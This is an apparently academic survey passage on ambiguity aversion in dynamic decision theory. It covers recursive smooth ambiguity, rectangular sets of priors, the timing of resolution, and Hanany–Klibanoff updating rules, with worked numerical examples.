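Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, studies the case where all the uncertainty resolves at a single date and only that date varies. His main result is that maxmin expected utility is the only model of ambiguity aversion that implies indifference to when the uncertainty resolves.

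To see when the agent is indifferent to the timing of resolution, let I(X) be her certainty equivalent, in utility, of a prospect X that resolves at the next date. Suppose that she receives a sure utility k at date 1 and X at date 2. At date 0 she values this plan at β I(k + βX) if the uncertainty resolves at date 1, and at β (k + β I(X)) if it resolves at date 2. Indifference requires I(k + βX) = k + β I(X), so adding a sure amount to X must add the same amount to I, and scaling X must scale I by the same factor. An exponential φ satisfies only the first condition, and a power function or logarithm satisfies only the second. In the smooth model only a linear φ satisfies both, as does the minimum over a set of priors outside that model.

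With a prize of 10 units of utility at date 2, β = 0.9 and φ(x) = −exp(−x), the trick coin is worth 2.24 at date 0 if it is tossed at date 1 and 2.18 if it is tossed at date 2. She prefers the early toss because the prize is then discounted to its date-1 value of 9 before the two models are compared, which narrows the gap between their expected values. In the ticket example she preferred later news because the announcement resolved the risk and left only the ambiguity.

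Wanting to know early is not irrational in itself, and the Epstein–Zin preferences that economists already use imply a taste for early or late news unless r equals ρ. But φ controls this taste as well as ambiguity aversion. A researcher who raises ambiguity aversion to fit stock returns also changes how much the consumer cares about when she finds out, and some of the resulting premium may come from her taste for timing.

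### Whole plans and the smooth formula

After any history, the recursive agent ranks prospects that resolve within one period by the ordinary smooth formula. Her ranking of longer plans may not match that formula for any prior over models. Savochkin and colleagues show when it does, under some technical conditions and for two forms of news. A match requires φ to be exponential, unless the ambiguity is confined to one of the two stages.

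This makes φ harder to interpret. In the original model, φ describes the agent's attitude to not knowing which model governs everything that will happen to her. In the recursion it describes her attitude to a single step, and her attitude to a ten-year plan depends on φ, β and how the news is spread over the ten years. Marinacci and colleagues similarly point out that, for recursive preferences in general, the one-step certainty equivalent reveals an agent's attitude only towards plans that resolve all their uncertainty at the next date and give constant consumption afterwards.

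### Preferring a plan that is worse in every case

The last drawback is the most surprising. Let φ be the logarithm and β = 0.9, and suppose the agent will toss the trick coin tomorrow. She can choose among three plans, whose payoffs are in utility.

| Plan | Today | Tomorrow, heads | Tomorrow, tails | Discounted total, heads | Discounted total, tails | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
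| A | 9 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 9 | 12.60 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 9 | 13.23 |
| C | 0 | 19.5 | 9.5 | 17.55 | 8.55 | 12.77 |

Plan A gives her 9 today and a prospect with expected utility of 8 or 2 tomorrow. The certainty equivalent of that prospect is 4, so the plan is worth 9 + 0.9 × 4. Plan B has the same discounted total however the coin lands, but the sure part arrives tomorrow with the coin's prize. The logarithm is less curved at higher values, so the ambiguity lowers the plan's value less, and she prefers B. Plan C gives her a smaller total than A whether the coin lands heads or tails, yet she also prefers C to A.

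She thereby violates monotonicity, which requires her to rank one plan at least as high as another if its consumption stream is at least as good in every state. An agent who violates it may pay to switch to a plan that she will consider worse once she learns the state, whichever state it is.

The example also shows why Marinacci and colleagues obtain their result. Under monotonicity, only the discounted total in each state matters, so moving a sure amount from today to tomorrow at the agent's own discount rate must not change the plan's value. The recursion must therefore satisfy k + β I(X) = β I(X + k/β), which means that adding a sure amount to X adds the same amount to I(X). In the smooth model, only a linear or exponential φ satisfies this. They prove that every recursive and monotone preference has a constant attitude toward whole plans as well as single steps. Their first theorem assumes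 that the agent learns nothing, as if she drew one ball from a new Ellsberg urn each period. With learning, the conclusion holds after every history.

If the agent also likes to hedge, her preferences must belong to the variational class. Such an agent calculates a plan's expected utility under each probability distribution, adds a penalty that is larger for distributions she finds less plausible, and values the plan at the lowest total. The exponential φ belongs to this class, but the logarithm and the power functions do not.

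A defender of these other functions can replace monotonicity with a weaker requirement, that a plan is never ranked lower if it gives at least as good consumption at every date in every state. The recursive agent meets this requirement. It does not apply to plans A and C, because C gives more tomorrow and less today. Someone who thinks that uncertainty at one date is a different burden from uncertainty at another need not accept that only the discounted total should count. Marinacci and colleagues leave the choice to the modeller, who must weaken monotonicity if ambiguity aversion is to vary with wealth in a recursive model. The problem does not arise when all payoffs arrive at the end, because the agent then cannot move a sure amount between dates. This is why the logarithm caused no such problem in the two-model bet.

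Keeping monotonicity is restrictive for applied work. Ju and Miao's power functions do not generally have the constant attitude it requires. The special case of their model with r and ρ both equal to 1 does, and it is easy to compute. But it fixes both the consumer's risk aversion and her willingness to shift consumption over time at 1, which gives up most of the three-way separation.

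## Restricting beliefs: rectangular sets of priors and the smooth counterpart

Recursive smooth ambiguity makes an agent consistent by changing how she values whole plans. A modeller can instead leave that valuation unchanged and find which beliefs would make her later choices agree with it. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) does this for maxmin expected utility, in which the agent judges a plan by its lowest expected utility across a set of priors.

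### Rectangular sets

Suppose the agent knows that she will learn at the next date whether an event E or its complement F has occurred. Her set of priors is rectangular if, for any three priors m, p and q in it, the set also contains

m(E) p(· | E) + m(F) q(· | F).

Here m gives the probabilities of E and F, p the conditional probabilities after E, and q those after F. If m, p and q are the same prior, the mixture is that prior. If they differ, the set must still contain the mixture, which combines the probabilities of the news under one prior with conditional probabilities from others. Rectangularity therefore never requires the agent to drop a prior, but it may require her to add some.

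With a rectangular set, she can find the worst case in steps. Let V(E) be the lowest expected utility of what remains of a plan after E, when she has applied Bayes' rule to every prior, and let V(F) be the same after F. The value of the whole plan is then

min over m of [ m(E) V(E) + m(F) V(F) ].

If every prior gives both E and F a positive probability, dynamic consistency and consequentialism follow as they did for the recursive smooth formula. If the set is not rectangular, a single prior must be the worst case for the whole plan, and that prior may not be the worst case once E has occurred.

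Epstein and Schneider also prove the converse. They impose five axioms on the agent's preferences at every date and after every history: she ignores payoffs that can no longer occur, her preferences have the maxmin form, she ranks plans that involve only known odds the same way at every date and in every state, she is dynamically consistent, and she rules out no event in advance. An agent satisfies all five exactly when she has a closed, convex and rectangular set of priors and updates each prior by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule follows from dynamic consistency, as it does under expected utility, and is not itself an axiom. The theorem assumes that the order in which news arrives is fixed and that the agent knows it in advance.

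### The urn's priors made rectangular

Epstein and Schneider apply the condition to the three-colour urn. Their agent thinks that between 15 and 45 of the 60 black and yellow balls are black, so the chance of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2, while the chance of red is 1/3. If she learns that the ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule puts the chance of red between 2/5 and 2/3 and the chance of black between 1/3 and 3/5. She then prefers to bet on red, regardless of her earlier plan.

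Her set is not rectangular for this announcement. The table compares it with its rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it, and gives the value of each bet in dollars for a prize of $100.

| | Original set | Rectangular hull |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of red | 33.3% | 20% to 55.6% |
| Chance of black | 16.7% to 50% | 16.7% to 50% |
| Chance of yellow | 16.7% to 50% | 16.7% to 50% |
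| Value of "red" | 33.33 | 20.00 |
| Value of "black" | 16.67 | 16.67 |
| Value of "red or yellow" | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Value of "black or yellow" | 66.67 | 44.44 |

With the hull, the agent prefers red to black and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". She is consistent, because she plans to bet on red in both cases, but she no longer makes the second of Ellsberg's usual choices. The hull also makes the bet on red ambiguous to her, although she knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. She would give it up for a lottery ticket with a known 25% chance of winning.

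The 20% comes from multiplying probabilities from two different urns. If 15 of the unknown balls are black, the chance that the ball is not yellow is 45/90, or 50%. If 45 are black, the chance of red among the balls that are not yellow is 30/75, or 40%. Multiplying these gives 20%, but no urn that fits the description has both properties.

Epstein and Schneider reply that the set in the maxmin formula need not list the probability laws the agent considers possible. It also reflects her reasoning backwards from the later choice, so she acts as if red might have a 20% chance but need not believe that it does. Her behavior also depends on the kind of announcement she expects. If she were going to hear whether the ball was red, her original set would already be rectangular, so she would still value a bet on red at $33.33. They conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in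 some settings.

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, finds the same drawback in statistical decisions. A policymaker must decide whether to approve a treatment for one population after a study of another. The effect in the study population is −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the effect in her own population lies within 1 of it. She is unsure how the two effects differ, but every prior in her set makes the average effect in her population zero. Before the study, approving the treatment is therefore worth 0 to her. Suppose the study identifies the sign of the effect correctly 80% of the time. The worst prior in her set gives an average effect of −1.8 after an unfavourable result and 0.6 after a favourable one. If she values approval by its worst case after each result and averages the two values, she gets −0.6, so she rejects a treatment she was willing to approve.

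The two worst cases come from different priors. One has possible average effects of −3 and 3 in her population, the other −1 and 1. Combining the worst cases implies a negative average effect, which every prior in her set excludes. In the example, a more accurate study makes this worse. Lim proves that, when all the decision maker's priors agree on how likely each study result is, the combination adds no new beliefs about the effect only if her ambiguity consists entirely of uncertainty among effects that the data could never tell apart. Lim recommends judging result by result only in that case.

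Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that because dynamic consistency concerns plans for contingencies, it should be judged using only the contingencies the agent foresees and plans for, not, as is usual, those a theorist fixes independently. So the card-betting subjects in Rotterdam, who did not know they would choose twice, were arguably not inconsistent when they switched to red.

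### Beliefs about the next step only

Rectangular sets arise naturally when a modeller starts from beliefs about the next step. Epstein and Schneider show that any choice of sets of one-step-ahead beliefs, one set for each history, generates exactly one rectangular set of priors. Their simplest example is a random walk that goes up or down by one at each date, where the agent knows only that the chance of going up lies in some interval around one half. They find dynamic consistency entirely appealing in such examples, which are common in macroeconomics and finance.

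Learning about a fixed quantity differs from holding separate one-step beliefs. Suppose the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and two agents consider a bet that exactly one of two tosses lands heads. The first agent thinks the coin has a single unknown bias θ, so her chance of winning is 2θ(1 − θ), which lies between 0.48 and 0.50. The second agent has separate one-step beliefs, so she allows the chance of heads to differ between tosses and to depend on the result of the first toss. Her chance of winning lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It is 0.4 if the chance of heads on the second toss is 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails.

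The second agent's set is rectangular, but after a hundred heads in a row she would still think the chance of heads lay between 0.4 and 0.6. The first agent learns from the tosses, and a modeller can make her set rectangular by giving her one-step beliefs that reflect her learning and taking the rectangular hull. But the enlarged set includes cases she had ruled out, where the coin's bias depends on past tosses.

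### Rebuilding the set after each observation

An agent who builds a new set of priors around each new estimate can also reverse her plan. In an example from *The Price of Relearning*, which examines this practice, a signal four times as likely under model H as under model L moves the agent's interval for the probability of H from [0.3, 0.7] to [0.632, 0.903]. She then chooses between a sure 0.3 and a risky option that pays 1 under H and −1 under L. With the updated interval, the risky option is worth 2 × 0.632 − 1 = 0.263, so she takes the sure amount, as planned. If she instead builds the interval [0.7, 0.9] around her new estimate of 0.8, the risky option is worth 0.4, so she takes it.

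Rectangularity cannot prevent this reversal because it links an agent's present and later beliefs within one set, and here she has replaced the set. Her plans are safe from reversal in every problem only if her earlier set is rectangular and her later sets are its Bayesian updates.

This restricts how fast a set may shrink. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on H by the same number for every prior (4 for this signal), so the ratio of the highest odds in the interval to the lowest stays at 5.44. In the rebuilt interval, it is only 3.86. A rule for building such intervals must keep this ratio constant to agree with earlier plans after any possible evidence. After ten favourable and ten unfavourable signals, the agent would be back at [0.3, 0.7]. A statistician who thinks twenty observations justify a narrower interval would have to break with the earlier plan.

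*The Price of Relearning* generalises the trade-off to evidence that can be arbitrarily weak and can bear on every difference between the models. With such evidence, an ambiguous set of beliefs cannot both agree exactly with earlier plans and close in on a single belief that still gives every model some weight. The restriction matters less if H or L is true, because the signals will then not stay balanced for long. Five more favourable signals than unfavourable ones would move the interval to [0.998, 0.9996].

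A rebuilt set can also be too wide. In a model of a shop that is learning how customers respond to its price, an interval rebuilt at the same confidence level is wider than the Bayesian update of the earlier interval. With parameters estimated from 28,947 weekly records of orange-juice sales, it is typically 1.63 to 2.22 times as wide, depending on the brand. A cautious shop then charges less and learns less about demand at the lower prices, so its uncertainty lasts longer. The proposed fix is to choose one shape for the set and use it at every date. The best shape is an average of those the statistician would otherwise have built.

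### Deciding when to stop learning

*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* constructs a rectangular set for an agent who learns about an unknown drift θ in continuous time. She observes a signal Z_t = θt + σB_t, where B is Brownian motion, σ is known, and θ is either −α or α. Her prior probability that θ = α lies between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2, so ε measures the ambiguity.

For each prior, she estimates the drift at every moment by filtering, as the investor did. If her set contained only these priors, she could be inconsistent, because the worst cases after two different histories might come from different priors. The model therefore includes every drift path that stays between the lowest and highest estimates at each moment. The value of a plan now is then the lowest expected value of what it will be worth later, and the plan she makes at the start remains the best.

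She has to choose between an urn that is half red and one in which the share of red balls is ½ + θ. Before she bets on a colour for a prize of 1, she may watch the signal at a cost of c per unit of time. Let r̂ be the solution of

2 ln( r/(1 − r) ) + 1/(1 − r) − 1/r = 2α³/(cσ²).

If ε is at least 2r̂ − 1, she bets on the known urn at once. If ε is smaller, she watches Z until it is far enough from zero in either direction and then bets on the ambiguous urn. Once she starts watching, she never bets on the known urn. Since she is certain that the drift is −α or α, she attributes a signal near zero to noise cancelling out the drift, and her beliefs are about what they were at the start.

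With α = 1/8, σ = 1 and c = 0.01, the cutoff for ε is 0.0488. An agent whose prior interval runs from 47.5% to 52.5% would therefore reject the chance to learn, while an ambiguity-neutral agent would always take it. In her worst case, the signal is as uninformative as possible. She fears that the drift has the opposite sign to Z, whichever sign Z takes. No single prior in her original interval implies this fear for both signs of Z. The rectangular set makes her consistent, but it also allows this worst case and so contributes to her refusal.

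The same model applies to a statistician who must decide between two hypotheses about the drift and can stop collecting data at any time. If every Bayesian with a prior in the set would stop and accept the same hypothesis, the ambiguity-averse statistician does the same. But when the two kinds of error carry the same loss, she may also stop at a point where all of those Bayesians would continue.

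*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* also argues against consistent planning. It questions why anyone would recommend a criterion that leads to inconsistent plans and then advise the agent to act strategically against her later selves.

### The theorem for smooth preferences

The smooth model has only the prior μ and the function φ, so there is no set of priors to enlarge. Savochkin and colleagues (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2025) found when an agent who values whole plans by the smooth formula can be both dynamically consistent and consequentialist. They assume a fixed announcement of E or F, at least two possible states after E, and a smooth, increasing and strictly concave φ.

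Let a be the probability of E under a model, and let f(p) be the plan's expected utility after the news if the probabilities are then p. Under the moment assumption described below, both properties hold only if the agent's preferences have one of these forms:

- There is no ambiguity about the news. The value is a Σ μ_E(p) φ(f(p)) + (1 − a) Σ μ_F(q) φ(f(q)), with a single known a.
- There is no ambiguity after the news. The value is Σ μ(a) φ( a f(p) + (1 − a) f(q) ), with a single known p after E and a single known q after F.
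- φ is exponential, φ(x) = −exp(−γx), and beliefs are separable. The value is −Σ μ(a) v_E(f, a) v_F(f, 1 − a), where v_E(f, a) = Σ μ_a(p) exp(−γ a f(p)), and v_F has the same form. In addition, v_E must rank plans in the same order for every possible a, and so must v_F.

Agreement among the models on the probability of the news does not by itself rule out ambiguity about the news. The models agreed in the fair-coin example, but the agent still reversed her plan because she averaged over the toss before applying φ. In the first form above, she applies φ before averaging over the news, so the value of the plan is the average of the later values and the Jensen gap is zero.

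The moment assumption limits how much weight the prior puts on models in which the news is possible but very unlikely. Among models that give E a positive probability, that probability raised to any power, including large negative ones, must have a finite average, and the same must hold for F. Any prior with finitely many models satisfies this. The urn agent's uniform prior over the share of black balls does not, because it includes models in which the chance of yellow is arbitrarily close to zero. The assumption is used to rule out logarithms and power functions. Without it, these functions also work for some unusual heavy-tailed priors, but Savochkin and colleagues say the practical relevance of such cases is unclear.

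They show with an example that separable beliefs exist when φ is exponential. There are two states after E and two after F, and the agent thinks the chance of E is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. If the chance of E is 1/3, the chance of the first state given E is 1/3 or 2/3, with equal weight. If the chance of E is 2/3, the chance of the first state given E is 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The second distribution is that of the average of two independent draws from the first.

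The agent must be less uncertain about what follows E in models where E is more likely. A payoff after E is weighted by a, the chance of E, so her effective ambiguity aversion there is γa, which is twice as high when a is 2/3 as when it is 1/3. The narrower beliefs offset this exactly. With γ = 1, a prize of 9 units of utility in the first state is worth 4.14 given E, whether a is 1/3 or 2/3. If her beliefs were equally spread in both cases, the prize would be worth 4.14 if a were 1/3 and 3.85 if it were 2/3. Her choice between the prize and a sure 4 would then depend on how much weight she gave each value of a, and payoffs after F would affect that weight. It is hard to think of evidence that would give someone such precisely matched beliefs.

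With three or more possible announcements, the agent can combine the forms. Suppose a ball is red, blue or yellow, and light or dark, and the agent will learn only its colour. She knows the chance of red is 1/3, but not how many red balls are light. She does not know how the other 2/3 divides between blue and yellow, but she knows half of each are light. If she evaluates red balls and the others separately, she can satisfy both properties with any φ that meets the smoothness and concavity assumptions. She remains averse to ambiguity after "red", but maximises expected utility after "blue" or "yellow". For maxmin preferences, by contrast, rectangularity is the only condition for any number of announcements.

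### Two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias

Parameter learning does not have any of these forms, as the trick coin shows. The agent will see the first of two tosses before she makes her choice. Under a model with bias θ, the chance of heads on the first toss is θ, and so is the chance of heads on the second toss after heads on the first. Once we fix the chance of the news, we have also fixed what follows it, and so

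v_E(f, θ) = exp( −γθ [ θ f(HH) + (1 − θ) f(HT) ] ),

where f(HH) and f(HT) are the payoffs after two heads and after heads then tails. Separability requires every θ to rank plans in the same order. Consider the bet that pays 10 if the second toss lands heads and the option to pass for a sure 6. With θ = 0.8, the bet has an expected payoff of 8 and ranks above passing. With θ = 0.2, it has an expected payoff of 2 and ranks below.

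The decision tree from the first section illustrates the consequences, where only the payoff after tails on the first toss changes. The table gives the agent's ex ante certainty equivalents for γ = 0.2.

| Payoff if the first toss lands tails | Plan to bet after heads | Plan to pass after heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 8.40 | 7.86 |

She plans to pass if tails pays nothing and to bet if tails pays 10. The payment after tails helps her if the coin favours tails, and the bet helps her if it favours heads. Together they give her an expected 8.4 under both models. After heads she faces the same coin and the same two options whatever tails would have paid, so any rule for choosing that ignores the payoff after tails must break one of the two plans. If she uses Bayes' rule and keeps φ, she values the bet at 6.09 and takes it, which breaks her plan to pass when tails pays nothing.

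Separability fails in the same way for any two biases strictly between 0 and 1. The first toss is informative because a model that makes heads likely on one toss also makes it likely on the next. The separability condition rules out this link by requiring that the likelihood of the news not affect how she ranks what comes after it.

Marinacci and colleagues test for dynamic consistency with an equation that links the certainty equivalents of whole plans to one-step certainty equivalents. The equation does not assume the maxmin or the smooth form. It is the law of iterated expectations if both certainty equivalents are ordinary averages, and it is rectangularity for maxmin preferences. If the agent's attitude to ambiguity is constant and some one-step certainty equivalent solves the equation, she is dynamically consistent. If she learns, the test has one equation for each history. For the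 trick coin with γ = 0.2, no solution exists, because the better choice after heads depends on what tails would have paid. An agent who learns about the coin and values whole plans by the smooth formula must therefore give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism.

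## An updating rule that keeps the original plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism, for maxmin preferences in a 2007 article and for ambiguity-averse preferences in general in a 2009 article. Their agent keeps u, φ and her original way of valuing plans. When evidence arrives, she changes only the weights on the models (or, with maxmin preferences, the set of priors), and the change may depend on the plan she chose as well as on what she observed.

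### The smooth rule

In the two-model bet, the planner and the later self disagreed because they evaluated φ′ at different amounts. The planner weighs a small change after history h by μ(θ) P_θ(h) φ′(V_θ) under each model, while the later self weighs it by μ(θ | h) φ′(V_θ(h)). Now let the later self replace the posterior with new weights w(θ), still to be determined. They agree about every small change if w(θ) φ′(V_θ(h)) is proportional to μ(θ) P_θ(h) φ′(V_θ). By Bayes' rule μ(θ) P_θ(h) is itself proportional to the posterior, so the solution is

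w(θ) = μ(θ | h) × φ′(V_θ) / φ′(V_θ(h)), divided by the sum of these products over all models.

Hanany and Klibanoff call this the smooth rule. Both V_θ and V_θ(h) refer to the plan the agent chose. Agreement about small changes is enough. Because φ is concave and she can mix any two available plans, a plan that no small change improves is the best one.

In the bet, the posterior after the favourable signal g is 0.8 on G and 0.2 on B. At the planned size of 25/24, the ratios φ′(V_θ)/φ′(V_θ(h)) are 1.05 and 0.2, as before. The products are 0.84 and 0.04, which normalise to 21/22 and 1/22. She now maximises

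(21/22) ln(100 + 30L) + (1/22) ln(100 − 80L),

and the best L is again 25/24. She now values this bet at €119.50 after g, against €86.87 with the Bayesian weights. She has no reason to pay for the right to order before opening the envelope, since she orders the same bet either way.

The rule moves weight towards models under which the rest of the plan is good compared with the whole plan. Bayes' rule still holds for the marginal weights, which are μ(θ)φ′(V_θ) scaled to add up to one. Before the signal, the planner's marginal weights are 0.4 on G and 0.6 on B. Applying Bayes' rule to these after g gives 8/11 and 3/11, which are the later self's marginal weights under the smooth rule. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that every dynamically consistent rule that keeps φ has this property at the chosen plan. Borgonovo and colleagues treat such weights as a distorted prior and use it to solve the investor's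 problem.

The smooth rule is not the only dynamically consistent one. After g, the agent could merge the two models into a single one in which G has a probability of 8/11. She would then be indifferent between all sizes of bet, because 30 × 8/11 equals 80 × 3/11, so the planned size would only tie for best. Hanany and Klibanoff object that such a rule removes all ambiguity as soon as she learns anything. They prove that the smooth rule is the only dynamically consistent rule among those that multiply the Bayesian weights by positive factors that do not depend on the prior. The smooth rule also gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, because with two pieces of evidence, the φ′ evaluated after the first appears once in a denominator and once in a numerator, and cancels.

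### Different weights from the same evidence

The rule's drawback is easiest to see in the variation that pays €200 under G and €50 under B after the unfavourable signal. The evidence and the terms of the bet after g stay the same.

| Payoff after the other signal, under G and B | Planned bet | Bet after g, Bayesian weights | Smooth-rule weight on G | Bet after g, smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
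| €100 and €100 | 25/24 | 1/3 | 0.95 | 25/24 |
| €200 and €50 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0 |

The posterior probability of G is 0.8 in both rows. The smooth rule raises this probability in one row and lowers it in the other because of payments the agent can no longer receive.

Even evidence unrelated to the models can change the weights. In the fair-coin version of the bet, the plan was worth €125 under G and €83.33 under B, and after heads it was worth €150 and €66.67. The smooth rule multiplies the weights by 1.2 and 0.8, so the weight on G rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after an unrelated coin toss. If a second agent started with the same beliefs but had the mirror-image bet, which gains under B and loses under G, her weight on G would fall to 0.4 after the same toss. These weights are better understood as what each agent needs, given her φ, to go through with her plan than as judgments about how likely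 G is.

Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, use ambiguity aversion to explain why people who agree about what a signal means can move in opposite directions after seeing it. With two models, Bayesian updating does not allow this, because the signal multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

### Discarding priors

An agent with maxmin preferences has no weights to adjust, so she applies Bayes' rule to some of her priors and discards the others. Hanany and Klibanoff's example is an urn with 120 balls. With the colours renamed to match the earlier urn, 40 balls are red, between 30 and 50 are black, and the rest are yellow. Once she learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, the probability of red is between 4/9 and 4/7. If yellow paid nothing, she planned to bet on red, so she keeps only the priors that now put the probability of red at 1/2 or more. If yellow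 paid, she planned to bet on black, so she keeps only those that put it at 1/2 or less.

With only two options, a single belief, that the chance of red is exactly 1/2, would support both plans without depending on either. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option, which pays 19/36 of the prize if the ball is red or black and leaves the payoff on yellow unchanged. She would not choose this option in advance in either problem. She will not switch to it later only if the chance of red is at least 19/36 in the first problem and at most 17/36 in the second, and no single belief satisfies both conditions.

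The third option also affects which priors she may keep, although she never wanted it. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a consistent rule for maxmin preferences must depend on the available alternatives as well as the chosen plan. The rule for smooth preferences depends only on the plan, because those preferences have no kinks. If the set of priors is rectangular with respect to the news she expects, she can keep all of them, and the version of the rule that discards the fewest priors then updates each one by Bayes' rule.

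### Only the chosen plan is protected

The agent later agrees with the planner on the best plan but may rank the other plans differently. In advance, she valued the largest bet, 5/4, at €101.98 and not betting at €100. After g, the largest bet is worth nothing to her under any rule that leaves some weight on B, since she would lose everything there. If the broker then withdrew all sizes except 0 and 5/4, she would not bet, though the planner would have chosen 5/4.

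Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule that updates μ and keeps φ can preserve the ranking of all available plans, or protect the chosen plan against every plan that was never available. They argue that consistency about the best plan is what matters, because an agent can only reverse a plan she actually chose.

Machina and Schmeidler proposed a rule that preserves the whole ranking. After g, the agent keeps using the first-date formula and fills in the payoffs she would have received after the other signal. In the bet, she would maximise ½ ln(100 + 24L) + ½ ln(100 − 16L) at both dates. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that her updated preferences are then no longer smooth ambiguity preferences, so a modeller cannot describe them as new beliefs combined with the old φ.

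### The charge of honouring sunk costs

In the critics' fee example, an agent bets on black if she paid to improve her payoff on yellow, and on red if she did not. The example applies to any agent who keeps dynamic consistency this way. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, an earlier draft of their critique, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) also object to the updating rule itself, because the agent has the same information about the ball whether or not she paid, yet discards some priors in one case and keeps them in the other. They would ask her, "Why let a state irrelevant to your present situation affect your decision?" They can conceive of such distortion as a psychological bias but not as rational behaviour.

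The comparison with sunk costs is partly unfair. With the exponential φ, the smooth rule multiplies each posterior weight by exp(−γ(V_θ − V_θ(h))). A fee that the agent pays whatever happens lowers V_θ and V_θ(h) by the same amount, so it cancels and has no effect on her weights. Her weights do depend on the better payoff on yellow that the money bought, which made black a good hedge. With a logarithmic φ the fee also matters, but it would matter under Bayesian updating too, because she is poorer and therefore more averse to ambiguity. The rest of the objection still holds, since she can no more obtain the payoff on yellow than recover the fee.

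Hanany and Klibanoff wrote their main arguments for letting the past count before the charge appeared, so they do not address it directly. They argue that every way of accommodating the usual urn choices makes behaviour depend on something that looks irrelevant. A recursive agent's choices depend on when news arrives, even if she can do nothing with it. A consistent planner's choices depend on whether she must act before or after the news. Their agent is indifferent to both kinds of timing, but her later preferences depend on the plan she made. They add that an agent who could pick an updating rule in advance would always pick a dynamically consistent one, because it gives her the highest value by her preferences at that date. That is true, but it will not persuade a critic who thinks the later self has better information and no reason to care what the earlier one wanted.

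Al-Najjar and Weinstein also call the rule circular. An agent updates her beliefs to find the best action after seeing the evidence, but under this rule she needs to know the best plan before she can update. A Bayesian can wait and solve only the part of the problem she reaches, which may take exponentially less work in a large decision tree.

### Why not simply stick to the plan?

If the agent must work out the whole plan first, she could just carry it out and ignore whatever she later prefers. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this in 1990, calling it resolute choice, but did not specify how the agent brings her later choices into line with the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff present their rule as a way to do this. Under it, she follows the plan because she still prefers it, so she needs no willpower. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the rule then offers no guidance beyond making the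 best plan and sticking to it.

As long as nothing unplanned happens, they are right, and an observer could not tell the two agents apart by what they do. The agents differ when someone makes an offer that the plan did not cover. Suppose that after g a stranger offers to buy the agent's position for a sure amount. Resolve alone does not determine whether she accepts. Under the smooth rule she refuses anything below €119.50, while with Bayesian weights she would sell for €86.87. But if the planner had known that such an offer would follow g, she would have wanted to accept any price above €104.14, because a sure amount after g narrows the gap between the models. In this case, the minimum price under the smooth rule is more than €15 above the planner's. An agent who wanted to respond to unforeseen offers as the planner would have to use Machina and Schmeidler's rule.

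### Games and statistical decisions

Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji apply the smooth rule to games in *Incomplete information games with ambiguity averse players*, where each player has smooth ambiguity preferences and is unsure of something about the others, such as their costs. They require each player's strategy to be optimal whenever she moves, given the others' strategies, and show that this is equivalent to optimality under beliefs updated by the smooth rule. A modeller has to find the strategies and the updated weights together, because the value of a player's plan under each model depends on the other players' strategies. *Compromise, Don't Optimize* (2020) also generalises perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the usual solution concept for such games, but its players look for actions that do reasonably well under each of their updated priors.

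Hanany and Klibanoff's approach also extends to other kinds of preference. If an agent has one reference distribution and penalises departures from it by their relative entropy, the rule reduces to applying Bayes' rule to that distribution. Hanany and Klibanoff also adapt their results to criteria based on regret, the shortfall from the best action the agent could have taken.

Regret is central to *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), an application in statistics. A minimax statistician chooses, before seeing the data, the decision rule with the best worst case. That rule is also the best response to a particular prior, called the least favourable prior. If she updates this prior by Bayes' rule after seeing the data, she still wants to follow her rule. If some other action were better after a set of possible results, she could have changed her rule for those results alone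 and done better against the least favourable prior, so her rule would not have been the best response.

The paper then uses the updated prior to check the plan. If following the rule after the data requires beliefs that nobody would find reasonable, the rule may be at fault. Minimax-regret rules sometimes fail this check in realistic problems of choosing a treatment and combining evidence, and the paper proposes alternative criteria that remain credible after the data. In the two-model bet, the nearest equivalent is the marginal weight of 8/11 (0.73) on G after the signal. The evidence supports 0.8, so an ambiguity-neutral observer would want a larger bet than 25/24 but would not find that bet unreasonable.

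## Rewriting the problem with a distorted prior

Under the smooth rule, the agent's marginal weights on the models follow Bayes' rule even though her beliefs do not. If we knew her initial marginal weights, we could use them as the prior of an ambiguity-neutral Bayesian and find the agent's plan by standard methods. But the weights depend on the plan, so Borgonovo and colleagues solve for both together, for an investor who learns from prices. The resulting weights are the distorted prior, Q*.

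### Ambiguity aversion as a penalty on priors

In units of utility, the smooth model values a plan at φ⁻¹( Σ_θ μ(θ) φ(V_θ) ). If φ is concave, this number is also a minimum over priors:

φ⁻¹( Σ_θ μ(θ) φ(V_θ) ) = min over Q of R(Q, E_Q), where E_Q = Σ_θ Q(θ) V_θ.

Q can be any prior over the same models, and E_Q is the plan's expected utility for an ambiguity-neutral Bayesian who holds it. The function R raises E_Q by more the further Q lies from the agent's own prior μ. We can picture an opponent who chooses the prior that makes the plan look worst, but who has to pay for moving away from μ. The form of R depends on φ:

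| φ(x) | R(Q, E_Q) |
|---|---|
| x^λ/λ, with λ below 1 and not 0 | E_Q × [ Σ_θ μ(θ) (Q(θ)/μ(θ))^(λ/(λ−1)) ]^((1−λ)/λ) |
| ln x | E_Q × exp( Σ_θ μ(θ) ln(μ(θ)/Q(θ)) ) |
| −exp(−γx) | E_Q + (1/γ) Σ_θ Q(θ) ln(Q(θ)/μ(θ)) |

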